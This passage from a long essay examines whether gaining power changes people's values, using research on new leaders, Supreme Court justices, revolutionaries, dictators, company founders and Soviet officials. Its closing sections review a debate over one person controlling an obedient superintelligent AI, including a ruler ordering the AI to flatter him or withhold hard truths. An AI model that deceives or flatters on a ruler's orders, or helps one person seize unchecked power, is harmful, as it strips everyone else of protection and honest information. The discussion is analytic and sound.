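After promotion, some of these traits moved in the other direction. SC Women Lead's *Two Personality Traits Predict Future Leaders* quotes a passage reporting that new leaders became less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious, and adds that they became more self-confident. Conscientious people are organised and dependable, so a decline in that trait sounds like a change for the worse.

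However, Li and colleagues found the opposite in *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?*. They ran two studies, each measuring people three times, and matched employees who became leaders with employees who had seemed as likely to be promoted but weren't. The new leaders became slightly more conscientious, apparently because their jobs demanded more of them. Their emotional stability didn't clearly change. The two teams used different comparison groups, which may explain why their results disagree. We can't safely conclude from either result that leadership makes people more or less dependable.

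Personality traits differ from values. A manager can become less organised without caring less about her staff, and a very conscientious official can carry out a cruel policy well. The German results are more useful as a warning about when to take the first measurement. If people start changing while they compete for a post, a researcher who first met the reformer during her campaign would be measuring someone the pursuit of power had already changed.

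### Supreme Court justices, who hold office for life

US Supreme Court justices have great power and few career pressures, because they serve for life, don't face voters, and have no higher court to join. If judges' values stay fixed and incentives explain most changes in officials' conduct, the justices' decisions should be unusually stable.

*Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) examined votes from 1937 to 2005 and found that most long-serving justices changed ideologically. Of the 26 who served at least ten terms, 12 moved left, 7 moved right, 3 changed in more complicated ways and 4 did not change. Sandra Day O'Connor moved left in the early 1990s, about a decade after she joined the Court. David Souter, whom a Republican president had appointed as a reliable conservative, grew more liberal in almost every term.

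Epstein and colleagues used a statistical model to show this, because counting liberal votes wouldn't be enough when the cases change every year. The model gives each justice a position *θ* on a left-right scale and each case a cut point *c*. A justice tends to vote the conservative way if *θ* is higher than *c*. Because justices' careers overlap, the model can compare people who never sat together. Earl Warren served with William Brennan, who later served with Antonin Scalia, so the model can use Brennan's votes to compare Warren with Scalia.

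The model can only detect justices moving relative to one another, which limits what it can show about power. If *θ* rose by the same amount for all nine justices, they would cast the same votes as if their positions had stayed still and every *c* had fallen. The model attributes such a shift to the cases, so if power made all the justices harsher at the same rate, the model would show no drift.

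*Drift, Draft, or Drag* uses the same scores to argue that justices respond strategically to new colleagues, which could explain even the relative movement. When a new appointment pushed the Court in one direction, the Court as a whole tended to move back, especially in 1938–1948 and 1975–1995. A justice who votes further left to offset a conservative newcomer may want the same legal outcomes as before. This explanation works less well for the 1950s to the early 1970s, when justices often ignored such shifts or added to them.

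The timing of these shifts also offers some evidence. If joining the Court only freed a judge to act on views she had been holding back, she should change soon after arriving and then settle. Warren fits this pattern, since he became more liberal after his first two terms and was consistent from 1955 onwards. Anthony Kennedy also moved left early and then stayed there. O'Connor's late turn and Souter's long drift look more like learning or a gradual change in values.

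The justices held power for decades, much longer than anyone in the other studies, but there is no comparison group of similar lawyers who narrowly missed appointment. Some of the drift may come from age or from changes in the country. The justices also drifted in different directions, which doesn't suggest that power affects everyone the same way. Whether moving left or right is a change for the worse depends on one's politics.

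Harry Blackmun's career shows that a judge's votes can be a poor record of his values. In 1972 he dissented when the Supreme Court struck down the country's death penalty laws. In 1994 he announced that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death" and would vote against every execution. He had already written in his 1972 dissent that he abhorred capital punishment, but he thought then that the decision belonged to legislatures. Two decades of cases convinced him that no set of rules could make the penalty fair. If we take both opinions at face value, much of what changed was his belief about what courts could achieve. So someone extrapolating his 1972 values might have reached his later position by giving him the facts he went on to learn.

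## What revolutionaries and founders did after they won

Revolutionaries who win can often rewrite the rules they govern under, so they gain far more power than mayors and judges, who take office under rules that other people wrote. They also tend to leave a record of what they wanted beforehand, because they had to persuade people to join them. Comparing that record with what they did in office is the most direct way to see how great power changes people, although the method has serious problems.

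### How revolutionaries wrote before and after victory

In an early study, *Revolutionary leaders* (1976), Suedfeld and Rank scored writings by about twenty revolutionaries from before and after they won. They scored them for integrative complexity, which measures how a person reasons about a subject, regardless of their opinion of it. Its two parts are differentiation and integration. Differentiation means recognising more than one legitimate viewpoint or more than one side of a problem. Integration means connecting them, for example by describing a trade-off.

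Scores run from 1 to 7. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, illustrates them with paragraphs about whether people should have to retire at 65. At 1, the writer insists that the old must make way for the young and dismisses the opposing view as clearly wrong. At 3, the writer accepts both that the young bring fresh ideas and that the old have valuable experience. At 5, the writer combines the two views, proposing that the young develop technology while the old help to plan its use. At 7, the writer explains the dispute through a broader view of society and shows how its parts affect one another. Even numbers are for paragraphs in between.

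*Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) describes the usual procedure for guarding against bias. One researcher picks paragraphs at random and removes, as far as possible, anything that identifies the writer or the date. Others then score the paragraphs.

Revolutionary leaders who moved from low to higher integrative complexity after taking power were more likely to keep their positions and reputations than those who didn't. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, report that studies of elected politicians found the same pattern. This shift makes sense because a rebel can do well by naming one enemy and one solution, but a government has to weigh budgets, factions and foreign powers.

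Security could also produce complexity, though. Severe stress lowers the scores, so a leader whose rivals are about to remove him may write more simply because he is in trouble. Suedfeld and colleagues also stress that complexity has nothing to do with morality, so a rise in it doesn't mean that a leader has become a better person. The American abolitionists of the 1850s scored low, and at Munich in 1938 Neville Chamberlain's reasoning was more complex than that of Hitler, who outmanoeuvred him.

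### Whether they thought differently or only spoke differently

In 1981 the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared what American presidents from McKinley to Ford said while campaigning with what they said in office. All except Herbert Hoover spoke in a more complex way once elected. They may have learned how complicated government is, or they may have simplified their campaign statements to win votes.

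Scientific American's *Your Favorite Candidate Speaks Simplistically. That's OK. For Now* favours the second explanation, because presidents who ran again went back to speaking simply, though they presumably hadn't forgotten what they had learned in office. But campaigns are also exhausting, and exhaustion can make people think more simply. Robert E. Lee's complexity scores fell from 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, as his army weakened. They rose to their highest level yet as soon as he decided to surrender, and stayed there for the rest of his life.

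Comparing public statements with private ones should help distinguish image management from a real change in thinking, because a politician who is only managing her image has less reason to simplify in private. Of five studies that made this comparison, two found the difference that image management predicts and three did not. Suedfeld and Rank's study was one of the three, which suggests that the revolutionaries did think differently after they won. However, famous people may write even their letters and diaries with future readers in mind. Suedfeld and colleagues add that if people also try to impress themselves, no evidence could refute the image-management explanation.

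The reformer's speeches could become more complex after her election without any change in her values. She may have learned how hard it is to pass a budget, which is an information effect, or dropped slogans that no longer win votes, which is an incentive effect. Complexity scores from people who had lost power would help show how much depends on holding office, but Suedfeld and colleagues knew of no such study in 2003. The nearest evidence comes from Canada, where members of parliament from the governing party gave more complex speeches than members of the opposition.

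### The motives of 297 dictators

Complexity scores measure how leaders reason but not what they want. A political scientist tried to determine what motivated 297 dead dictators who had held power at some point between 1945 and 2008. He read 695 obituaries, mostly from major American and British newspapers, and judged whether each dictator mainly wanted power and wealth for himself or to carry out policies he believed in.

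The obituaries described 43% of the dictators as having beliefs or goals beyond their own power, and 16% as driven by power, wealth or opportunism. The researcher also rated how policy-driven each man was overall on a four-point scale, leaving out a few who had not seemed to want power at all. He placed 25% in the top category and 44% in the next. The two middle categories were hard to tell apart, so the safest conclusion is that about a quarter were clearly driven by policy. Other evidence of the dictators' motives was also mixed. About 13% had clearly enriched themselves, 29% lived modestly, at least in public, and 7% chose to give up power entirely.

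Obituaries are convenient because they are short and comparable, and their writers often knew the country well, but they are weak evidence of motives. The researcher counted a man among the 43% if his obituary called him a communist, yet many people have joined communist parties to advance their careers. He compared 15 of his judgements with biographies and histories and found no general tendency to overstate dictators' idealism. This is reassuring, although biographers also have to rely on what a dictator let people see.

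The dictators' motives seemed to change over time in only 5% of cases. This is weak evidence against value change, because an obituary of a few pages could easily miss a gradual shift. Motives were also unrelated to how authoritarian the regime was. If unchecked power makes rulers care more about ruling, the least restricted ones should have looked the most self-seeking. Rulers who had concentrated power in their own hands did tend to look that way, but concentrating power was itself a reason to judge them self-seeking.

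A dictator who pursues policy goals isn't necessarily better than one who pursues money. Pol Pot, whose regime killed well over a million Cambodians, was deeply committed to his ideology.

### Revolutionaries and mass killing

Sincere belief may even make a ruler more dangerous. Nam Kyu Kim's *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2016) compared revolutionary leaders with others in 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. Kim counted leaders as revolutionary if they had led an irregular seizure of power, violent or not, and their governments had then made radical changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership or the role of religion. The 85 revolutionary leaders held power for 13% of the years in the data, counting each country's years separately, but began 18 of the 41 campaigns of mass killing (44%).

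After accounting for war, political instability, income and other differences between countries, Kim estimated that the chance of a mass killing beginning in any given year was 1.3% under a revolutionary leader and 0.3% under other leaders. If those risks stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 12% under a revolutionary leader and 3% under other leaders.

Leaders who seized power irregularly but didn't transform society, such as most coup leaders, were not clearly more likely to begin a mass killing than leaders who took office in the normal way. A lack of restraint alone doesn't easily explain this, because coup leaders also escape many restraints. Kim thinks revolutions bring to power unusual people who have strong beliefs, tolerate risk and have used violence successfully. This is a selection explanation, although the experience of violence may also have changed them.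 Revolutionaries also often command disciplined organisations, which give them more power to kill, and Kim could not separate the effect of these organisations from that of the leaders' personal qualities.

The risk also depended on ideology. Some revolutionaries held what Kim calls exclusionary ideologies, which justify persecuting or eliminating whole categories of people. Their odds of starting a mass killing were about seven times those of leaders who had taken office in the normal way. The other revolutionaries' odds were less than twice as high as those leaders' odds, a difference chance could explain.

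The risk of killing didn't end once the new regime was secure. It was highest immediately after the revolution, but it began to rise again after about six years and was still raised among leaders who had ruled for ten to twenty-five years. Kim suggests that ageing revolutionaries grow disappointed with the society they built and try to revive the revolution, as Stalin did in the 1930s and Mao in the 1960s. If so, they killed because of values that hadn't changed. But a ruler whose values slowly worsened in office might also kill late in his career.

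Kim's definition of "revolutionary" depends partly on what a rebel's government did after he won. A rebel who promised to transform society and then settled for small reforms would not count, so the data can't show how often victory makes people more moderate.

### What three rebel movements wanted before they won

In *How Do Rebels Rule When They Win?*, the political scientist Kai Thaler used rebels' aims before victory to explain what happened afterwards. He compared movements that took power in Nicaragua in 1979, Uganda in 1986 and Liberia in 1997. All three had fought long civil wars against corrupt, repressive governments in very poor countries, so differences in their circumstances explain less of what followed than they otherwise might.

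Thaler distinguishes programmatic groups, which want to transform society and benefit most of the population, from opportunistic groups, which treat the state as a prize. UC Santa Barbara's *Why some rebel victories build states*, an article about his 2025 book, treats how much a group wants to change and whom it wants to benefit as separate questions. Thaler spent more than a year interviewing people and reading archives to answer them.

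The Sandinistas in Nicaragua were programmatic. As rebels they said they would reduce poverty and improve health and education, and in government they ran literacy and vaccination campaigns and redistributed land. Charles Taylor's movement in Liberia was opportunistic. During the war, its alternative government mainly supported his claim to power and made deals with foreign companies over Liberia's resources. As president, he kept using those resources to enrich himself and pay fighters loyal to him. His defenders say another war began before he could carry out his development plans, but new wars also began within months in Nicaragua and Uganda.

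Yoweri Museveni's movement in Uganda set up elected local councils during the war and expanded them afterwards. Museveni became "less and less of a socialist" as the fighting went on, so anyone who compared his student politics with his presidency might blame power for a change that began while he was still a rebel. He does seem to have changed his mind after winning about how long leaders should stay in office. In 1986 he blamed Africa's problems on leaders who stay too long, but he was still president nearly forty years later.

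If Thaler is right, someone who had studied Taylor's conduct during the war could have predicted much of his conduct as president. That counts against the idea that power transforms everyone who gets it. But three cases can't establish a general rule, and how each group governed may have influenced later memories of its aims.

Thaler also thinks that "power does corrupt". He says many programmatic movements gradually abandon their aims and favour their leaders and the leaders' friends, and gives the Communist Party of China and the African National Congress as examples. A party's values can change even if no member's values do. People who join an illegal opposition risk prison, while people who join a ruling party may get a good job, so careerists can slowly replace idealists.

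Turnover can't explain every case. Daniel Ortega led Nicaragua in the 1980s as one of several Sandinista commanders, and he left office when he lost the 1990 election. He returned to the presidency in 2007, ended term limits and jailed his main rivals before the 2021 election. Release is one possible explanation, because by then he had pushed aside most of the comrades who once shared power with him.

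Followers may also be part of the problem. *A Psychological Perspective on the Puzzle of Revolution* points out that revolutions quickly change names, laws and monuments but barely alter how leaders and followers treat each other. If people defer to a new ruler as they did to the last one, he faces the same temptations and hears the same flattery, which would produce incentive and information effects in almost anyone who took the job.

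### Mao, Mugabe, Rawlings and Washington

The table compares four leaders who came to power in revolutions, wars of liberation or coups. Individual cases like these contain details that large datasets leave out.

| Leader | Stated aims | Early conduct | Later conduct | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao Zedong | In the 1940s, a coalition government with room for private business | Gave small parties posts in 1949, but had hundreds of thousands of people executed within a few years | Caused a famine that killed tens of millions; launched the Cultural Revolution | Few, and fewer after he removed critics in 1959 |
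| Robert Mugabe | Majority rule and racial reconciliation, but also a one-party state | Expanded schooling; his troops killed thousands of a rival's supporters | Seized farms, attacked the opposition and presided over economic collapse | Constitutional protections for whites, which expired between 1987 and 1990 |
| Jerry Rawlings | An end to corruption, with power for ordinary people | Killings, torture and an end to the free press | Restored elections and left after two terms | Unrest at home and pressure from abroad |
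| George Washington | Independence under civilian government | Gave up command of the army in 1783 | Left the presidency after two terms | Congress, the states and his reputation, but very little in how he treated his slaves |

In 1945 a visitor asked Mao how the Communists would avoid the decay that had ruined earlier Chinese dynasties. Mao answered that democracy would prevent it because the people would supervise the government, but he never allowed them to. Still, it is hard to find a point at which power changed him, because he had already overseen violent purges of his own movement in the early 1930s and early 1940s. His promises also helped him attract allies during a civil war. The record therefore fits selection better than value change.

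False information made the famine during the Great Leap Forward worse. Local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain on the basis of those reports. Mao was partly responsible for his own ignorance. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a letter in 1959, Mao removed him, and other officials learned to keep quiet. It is unclear whether Mao still cared more about the revolution than about his own position by the time of the Cultural Revolution, since attacking senior colleagues served both.

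Mugabe is the usual example of a good leader who went bad. *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2016) notes that literacy in Zimbabwe rose from 45% to 80% in the 1980s and that Mugabe was shortlisted for the Nobel Peace Prize. By 2008 inflation had reached 231 million percent, and about a quarter of the population had left the country. The paper attributes the change in how he governed to his fear of punishment for past crimes, and does not assume that his values changed.

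Those crimes began in the 1980s, when his troops killed thousands of supporters of his rival Joshua Nkomo. Larcom and colleagues mention the killings but still hold that he did more good than harm in his first decade. People in the region where the killings took place would probably describe his career differently. Mugabe was conciliatory towards white farmers, who could not vote him out, and brutal towards Nkomo's party, which he saw as a threat to his rule. He turned on the farmers in 2000, after voters rejected his draft constitution and a new opposition party began to look capable of winning. He may have wanted to keep power at any cost throughout, while the threats to it changed. This suggests that he was responding to incentives, and that he was freer to act once the constitutional protections had expired. We can't tell from the public record whether he meant what he said about reconciliation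 in 1980.

Rawlings moved in the opposite direction. He took power in Ghana at the end of 1981, and killings, arrests and torture followed. Unrest and foreign pressure then pushed him towards reform. He restored elections in 1992, won twice, and handed over power to his main rival's party when his second term ended in January 2001. Larcom and colleagues quote a description of him as "a reluctant democrat", which suggests that incentives changed his behaviour.

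But pressure may not explain everything. Rawlings had first seized power in June 1979, executed several senior officers, including three former heads of state, and handed over to an elected president within four months, only to overthrow him two years later. So before his long rule began, he had shown that he was willing both to give up office and to use violence, and his values may have been mixed from the start. Nobody can be sure that he came to believe in elections, but he never tried to return to power by force after 2001.

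Washington gave up power twice, first as commander of the army and then as president. In 1783 he talked unpaid officers out of defying Congress, and he resigned his command later that year. He wanted to leave the presidency after one term and asked James Madison to draft a farewell address in 1792. His private letters express the same wish to go home, which makes it more credible that he meant it. Incentives may also have influenced him, since he cared greatly about his reputation and giving up power made him admired across Europe.

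Washington's power was most complete over the people he enslaved. Pennsylvania law let slaves claim their freedom if their owners kept them in the state for six months. As president he lived in Philadelphia, so he sent his slaves out of the state before then. In a private letter in 1791, he told his secretary to do this under a pretext that would deceive both the slaves and the public. He was careful to respect Congress in the same years, so, as with Leopold II, a change over time can't explain the contrast. Either the checks on him mattered a great deal or his concern for liberty didn't extend to everyone. His will ordered that the slaves he owned be freed after his wife's death, so he may have had doubts for some time before acting on them.

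### Founders who keep control of their companies

Political leaders who give up power usually give up money and safety too, so it is hard to tell whether they want power for its own sake. Company founders, however, can face a choice between keeping control and making more money. To grow, a company usually needs investors and experienced managers, who want shares and board seats in return. A founder who refuses may stay in charge of a smaller, less valuable business.

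Noam Wasserman studied 212 American start-ups for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). Half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years, and fewer than a quarter still held the job when their companies went public. Four out of five founders who stepped down were forced out, usually by investors.

In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), Wasserman examined 6,130 start-ups and asked whether the founder was still chief executive, controlled the board, or both. Each form of control was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. If control reduces a company's value, founders who hold on to it are giving up a lot of money to keep power. But the cause may run the other way, because investors compete to buy into promising companies and leave founders in control of weaker ones.

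Wasserman reports that many founders believe nobody else could run their company well, which may be another reason they hold on to control. A founder who is wrong about this resembles Fred choosing the wrong box, and better information might persuade her to leave. If she would stay even after learning that a successor would do better, she probably values control for its own sake.

Wasserman thinks founders differ in whether they mainly want wealth or control, and he advises them to decide early which matters more. He didn't measure what founders wanted both before they started and after years in charge, so his results can't show whether running a company makes people want control more. They do suggest that most founders who give up control do so because someone else can force them to. The reformer had no board of directors, and the courts and parliament that might have forced her to give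 up power were the ones she had promised to strengthen.

### Hindsight, propaganda and war

Washington and Mugabe, like King and Mandela, are famous partly because of how they turned out. Few biographers write about a rebel who made ordinary promises, governed tolerably and lost an election. The studies of dictators and revolutionary leaders avoid much of this selection bias by including everyone who fits a definition, but they contain far less information about what each person wanted.

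Early statements are also weak evidence, because revolutionaries write to win support. Mao promised a coalition when he needed allies, and Taylor borrowed the language of progressive opponents of the government. Comparing such promises with later conduct may exaggerate how much a leader changed. Private letters are better evidence, but they don't always survive. Thaler found few archives in Liberia and relied more on interviews, many of them in 2015, when people already knew what Taylor had done.

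War may also change people before they gain any power. Revolutionaries often spend years killing, hiding and losing friends, and those who win have learned that violence works. Some effects of war may fade quickly, as Lee's recovery after his surrender suggests, while others may last for life. Comparing rebels who won with rebels who fought the same war and lost would help separate the effects of war from those of power. Losers often end up dead or in exile, so the most useful comparison may be with rebels who signed a peace deal and went into opposition.

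## Whether the fear of losing power does the damage

Rulers often end up in exile, in prison or dead when they lose power, so they have good reason to cling to it. Fear of losing power may cause some of the harm they do, and bad information may cause more, because people who fear a ruler tend not to tell him the truth. A ruler who was safe and well informed might therefore govern much better, even with the same values.

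### How past crimes trap a ruler

Larcom and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain how promising rulers such as Mugabe become tyrants, while some brutal ones, such as Rawlings, reform. The ruler in the model has a fixed sum of money each year, *z*, from sources such as oil or foreign aid. He decides how much to keep for himself (*c*) and how much to spend on repression (*r*), such as jailing opponents. Both add to his record of wrongdoing, *S*:

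next year's *S* = *δS* + *r* + *χc*

Here *δ* is the share of his record that people still hold against him a year later, and *χ* is how bad they think taking money is compared with repression.

People put up with some wrongdoing, but they organise against a ruler once his record gets bad enough. Larcom and colleagues call this point the Mogadishu line, a term for the point at which peacekeepers start to fight. The ruler doesn't know where the line is. He takes a little more each year, and when nobody rebels, he concludes that he can probably get away with more.

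Once an opposition exists, he may lose office in any year. The probability, *p*(*r*), falls as he spends more on repression. If he loses office he suffers a punishment, Ψ(*S*), which is larger the worse his record is. He chooses *c* and *r* to maximise

enjoyment of his money − *p*(*r*) × Ψ(*S*) + [1 − *p*(*r*)] × value of still ruling next year

The second term creates the trap. Repression makes punishment less likely, which matters more to a ruler who has more to be punished for. But it also worsens his record, giving him even more reason to repress next year.

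The outcome depends on whether his record has passed a second threshold, the critical point, by the time the opposition forms. If it hasn't, he does better by backing down, and people gradually forget what he did. If it has, he settles into permanent repression.

### The same ruler in two countries

A simplified version shows how this can happen to a ruler whose values never change. Suppose that each year his bribes add 10 points to his record and the public forgets 40% of the points from earlier years. His record is 10 after one year and 16 after two (0.6 × 10 + 10). It then rises to 19.6, 21.8 and 23.1 over the next three years.

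When an opposition forms, he can tolerate it and stop taking bribes, which gives him a 40% chance of losing office that year. Or he can repress it, which reduces the chance to 10% but leaves him 6 points worse off, even counting the bribes he still takes. Repression and bribes together add 20 points a year to his record, *S*. If he loses office, his punishment equals his record. Looking one year ahead, he expects to lose 0.4*S* if he tolerates the opposition and 6 + 0.1*S* if he represses it. These are equal at the critical point, when *S* is 20.

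| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition forms when his record passes | 15 | 22 |
| His record when it forms | 16, after two years | 23.1, after five years |
| Expected loss if he tolerates it | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| Expected loss if he represses it | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| What he does | Tolerates it | Represses it |
| His record afterwards | Falls towards 0 | Rises towards 50 |

In Country B he can't easily stop repressing the opposition. Once his record is near 50, he expects to lose 20 points by tolerating it and 11 by repressing it, so he continues. He would have been better off if people had protested sooner.

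His values still matter, because his choice depends on how much he enjoys ruling. Suppose he plans for the rest of his career and cares as much about later years as about this one. If each year in office is worth 12 points to him, he makes the same choices as in the table. At 11 points he would tolerate the opposition in both countries, and at 13 he would repress it in both. So the country he rules affects his choice only if the value he places on office falls within a narrow range.

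### What the model can and can't explain

Larcom and colleagues think the model fits cases such as Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana. Nkrumah built schools and hospitals in his first years in government and was very popular. When the price of cocoa tripled in 1954, he raised export duties so that farmers gained nothing, and he answered the riots that followed with repression. By 1958 he could imprison people without trial, and in 1964 he declared himself president for life. Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia, by contrast, had banned rival parties by 1972 but legalised them again after protests in the 1980s, lost the 1991 election and left office peacefully.

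The model also suggests that more money makes the trap worse. A ruler with less to spend can't afford heavy repression, so the critical point is higher, and if *z* is low enough, the repressive outcome disappears. Rewarding a well-behaved autocrat with aid he can spend as he likes may therefore help turn him into a tyrant.

In one simulation, a ruler who enjoys repression for its own sake ends up treating his people better than a ruler who doesn't, because he meets opposition earlier. Larcom and colleagues take this as evidence that circumstances may matter more than character. But they also gave the crueller ruler less money and a public that forgets faster, and both make it easier to escape the trap. The simulation therefore shows only that circumstances can outweigh character if they differ enough.

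In the model, the ruler wants something the public doesn't want him to have, and he takes it before he has anything to fear. Fear doesn't cause this initial, modest misconduct, but it makes the eventual harm disastrous.

The historical cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because a ruler who had come to love power would also repress his opponents. An offer of safe exile would help to distinguish love of power from fear of punishment. A ruler who only feared punishment should accept an offer he believed, while one who loved ruling should refuse. Idi Amin of Uganda, Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines all went into exile, but each was about to lose power anyway, so their choices are weak evidence of what they wanted. Such offers have also become harder to believe since the International Criminal Court opened in 2002. The court may deter some rulers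 from committing crimes while giving those who have already committed them a reason to stay in power. Larcom and colleagues leave open which effect is larger.

### The Riazan meat scandal

Subordinates' fears can also keep a ruler from learning the truth. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to match American meat production, which meant roughly tripling its output. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) uses party archives to reconstruct what happened when Riazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow, promised to set an example.

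The Riazan region delivered about 48,000 tons of meat in 1958. Its party conference pledged 75,000 tons for 1959, and the regional party leader, Aleksei Larionov, telephoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later an official arrived from Moscow with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to raise the pledge to 150,000. Larionov agreed, and *Pravda* put the new pledge on its front page. In December the region announced that it had met the new pledge, although it had produced about 60,000 tons.

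Investigators later worked out where the rest had come from. Officials had bought 39,500 tons elsewhere, some of it in Moscow's shops, and submitted it as Riazan's own. Another 31,200 tons came from cattle that farms had weighed for the plan but kept for fattening, and some of these animals did not exist. At least 16,800 tons was meat sold back to the farms, which then delivered it again, often only on paper.

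People who objected took a serious risk. When a finance official brought up fraud, Larionov threatened to throw him out of the window. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev to ask where the meat was. The district's party secretary called a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate, then collected more than 60 signatures saying he had lied. A senior official in Moscow explained why he had dismissed a similar warning: "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?"

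The fraud came out that autumn, and Larionov killed himself shortly before Moscow was due to dismiss him. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed Khrushchev from power in 1964, they listed Riazan among his failures.

Fear wasn't enough to produce a lie this large. Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, a similar region whose leader also bullied his subordinates and wanted to lead the country in meat production. Officials in Kirov cheated much less. In Riazan, Larionov had spent a decade promoting and protecting the district secretaries he relied on, so they trusted one another enough to lie together. Officials in Kirov had weaker ties and were less willing to take the risk. A ruler who wants the truth may therefore need subordinates who neither fear him nor trust each other too much.

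Khrushchev also helped create his own ignorance. He had praised Larionov for years, visited Riazan to celebrate the pledge, and given a reception for its officials at the Kremlin. To protect Khrushchev's reputation, the official account still credited Riazan with about 100,000 tons even after investigators had established the real figure.

### What senior officials notice

Most people in authority don't threaten their subordinates with violence, but they may still miss what goes on below them. Kennedy (2012), in *Power and Dissent*, analysed a 1992 survey of 11,162 US federal employees and ranked them at five levels, from manual workers to executives. Of those surveyed, 17% said they had personally seen evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the past year.

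The odds of having seen any wrongdoing fell by 22% with each step up in rank. If the same ratio holds at every step, an executive's odds were 37% of a manual worker's (0.78⁴). But among people who had seen wrongdoing, the odds of reporting it rose by 16% with each step, though this result was barely statistically significant (*p* = .046). The first effect was stronger, so across the whole sample higher-ranking employees reported less wrongdoing.

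Fear seems to explain the second result. Senior employees worried less about retaliation, and once Kennedy accounted for that worry, rank no longer predicted who would report. These employees are the opposite of Larcom's trapped ruler, because for them feeling safer goes with doing the right thing.

Senior people may have noticed less because subordinates hid things from them, or because their work kept them away from the places where waste and fraud occur. Kennedy instead thinks that people who rise in a group come to identify with it and to see its practices as ethical. Senior employees did think their agencies treated them more fairly, which accounted for part of the difference. But people who have been promoted have an obvious reason to think promotions are fair, and an agency may also prefer to promote people who don't notice problems.

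Kennedy addressed selection in an experiment by telling randomly chosen participants that they had advanced in a group's hierarchy. The group then decided whether to lie to earn more money. Participants who had advanced identified more with the group and were less likely to object to its decision, whether it chose to lie or tell the truth. In a follow-up experiment, those who had advanced rated a group's questionable negotiating tactic as more ethical than others did, but were no less likely to object to it.

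If she is right, differences in information don't fully explain this. If a manager knows the facts but judges them more kindly because the group promoted her, showing her the facts again won't change her mind. She may have adopted the group's values, or she may be applying her old values with a bias she would reject if she recognised it.

### Would secure power make people better?

In 2026 two writers on AI risk publicly debated what would happen if one person controlled an AI that was far more capable than any human and did whatever that person asked. Both would prefer that nobody had such power. One, the optimist, still thought most people would use it well, and put the chance of a good outcome at 90% to 99%, but admitted this was a guess. The other, the critic, expected the ruler to treat everyone else badly. Some of the optimist's premises are much stronger than others.

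One argument is that power has never been secure. Kings who lost their thrones could be killed and see their families tortured, and competition for power rewards ruthlessness. So we can learn little from past rulers about how someone whom nobody could threaten would behave. A critic replied that rulers have usually behaved worse when they had less to fear from their subjects, and gave the example of Leopold II, who was far crueller in the Congo than in Belgium.

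The optimist answered that Leopold wanted rubber. This answer relies on the second premise, that rulers have mostly caused suffering through greed or ignorance, and rarely because they enjoyed it. A ruler with a superintelligent AI wouldn't need anyone's labour and wouldn't be fooled by a man like Larionov. The critic doubted that being unnecessary would make people safer. Early American settlers had little use for Native Americans' labour but still drove them off their land.

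Third, the optimist believes that most people wish others more good than harm, and that enormous wealth would make it easy to be generous. A simple calculation partly supports this. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction is log(own wealth) + 0.01 × log(everyone else's wealth), so he puts a hundredth as much weight on others' wealth as on his own. He would still give away about 1% of everything he had, which could make everybody rich if he controlled the resources of many planets. But if the weight on others is zero, he gives nothing, and if it is negative, he may spend a fortune on hurting them. Rival rulers might also each need every resource to keep up with the others, so the optimist would rather see one ruler than several.

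People who win power aren't typical. The optimist accepts this, and puts the chance that a likely winner would be truly horrible at 1% to 10%. If 1% of people are that bad and they are eight times as likely as others to reach the top, they would make up about 7% of those who do. Nobody could remove such a ruler, so even a 7% chance is a very large risk.

The fourth premise is that safety would make defensive and competitive motives fade. One reader of the debate objected that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A ruler might want to control what people read and say to keep their good opinion. The optimist replied that social anxiety is much milder than the fear of torture, and that the easiest way to be liked is to improve people's lives. That may not be true for a ruler whose AI could make people admire him whether or not he improved their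 lives.

### Whether a safe ruler would improve

The optimist's case so far relies on better incentives and better information. Its last premise is that the ruler's values would also change, because people's characters depend on their circumstances more than we usually think. On this view, a ruler with centuries of safety and honest advice would reflect, respond to criticism and become a better person. This resembles value extrapolation, except that the person would be ruling everyone else while reflecting.

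Another reader replied that comfort makes people complacent. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and a ruler with endless entertainment might never feel the need. The reader compared him to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and matures only if he asks to. That child probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself.

Unlimited time doesn't solve this, because the ruler could do something irreversible first. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he asks the AI to help him become wiser, and a 3 in 10,000 chance that he makes a change that rules this out for good, such as having the AI remove his capacity for self-doubt. The chance that he asks for wisdom first is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, even if he lives forever.

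The ruler also decides what kind of advice he gets. The critic thinks rulers want yes-men and would refuse an AI that second-guessed them. Years of flattery, in the critic's view, would leave the ruler seeing other people as less important or less real. The optimist expects a very capable AI to be honest unless someone tells it not to be, and points out that a ruler would remember giving that order, whereas people usually deceive themselves without knowing it. But the optimist concedes that leaders avoid people who raise painful questions, and that some would give the order anyway. The Soviet leadership kept repeating a false figure for Riazan after its own investigators had supplied the true one, so access to the truth doesn't guarantee that a government will act on it.

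### Leaders with nothing to fear

Power can worsen conduct even without any threat to the person who holds it. In a laboratory study by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders couldn't lose their position or face punishment, yet those with more power were more likely to enrich themselves at their followers' expense.

The model by Larcom and colleagues gives a similar result. A ruler who is certain that nobody can overthrow him spends nothing on repression, but he keeps all of *z* for himself every year. Other rulers take less because they fear crossing the Mogadishu line. His taking everything follows from the assumption that he doesn't care about his subjects, so it can't refute the view that most rulers would care at least a little. But the model does show that insecurity restrains a ruler before the opposition forms and can drive him to violence afterwards.

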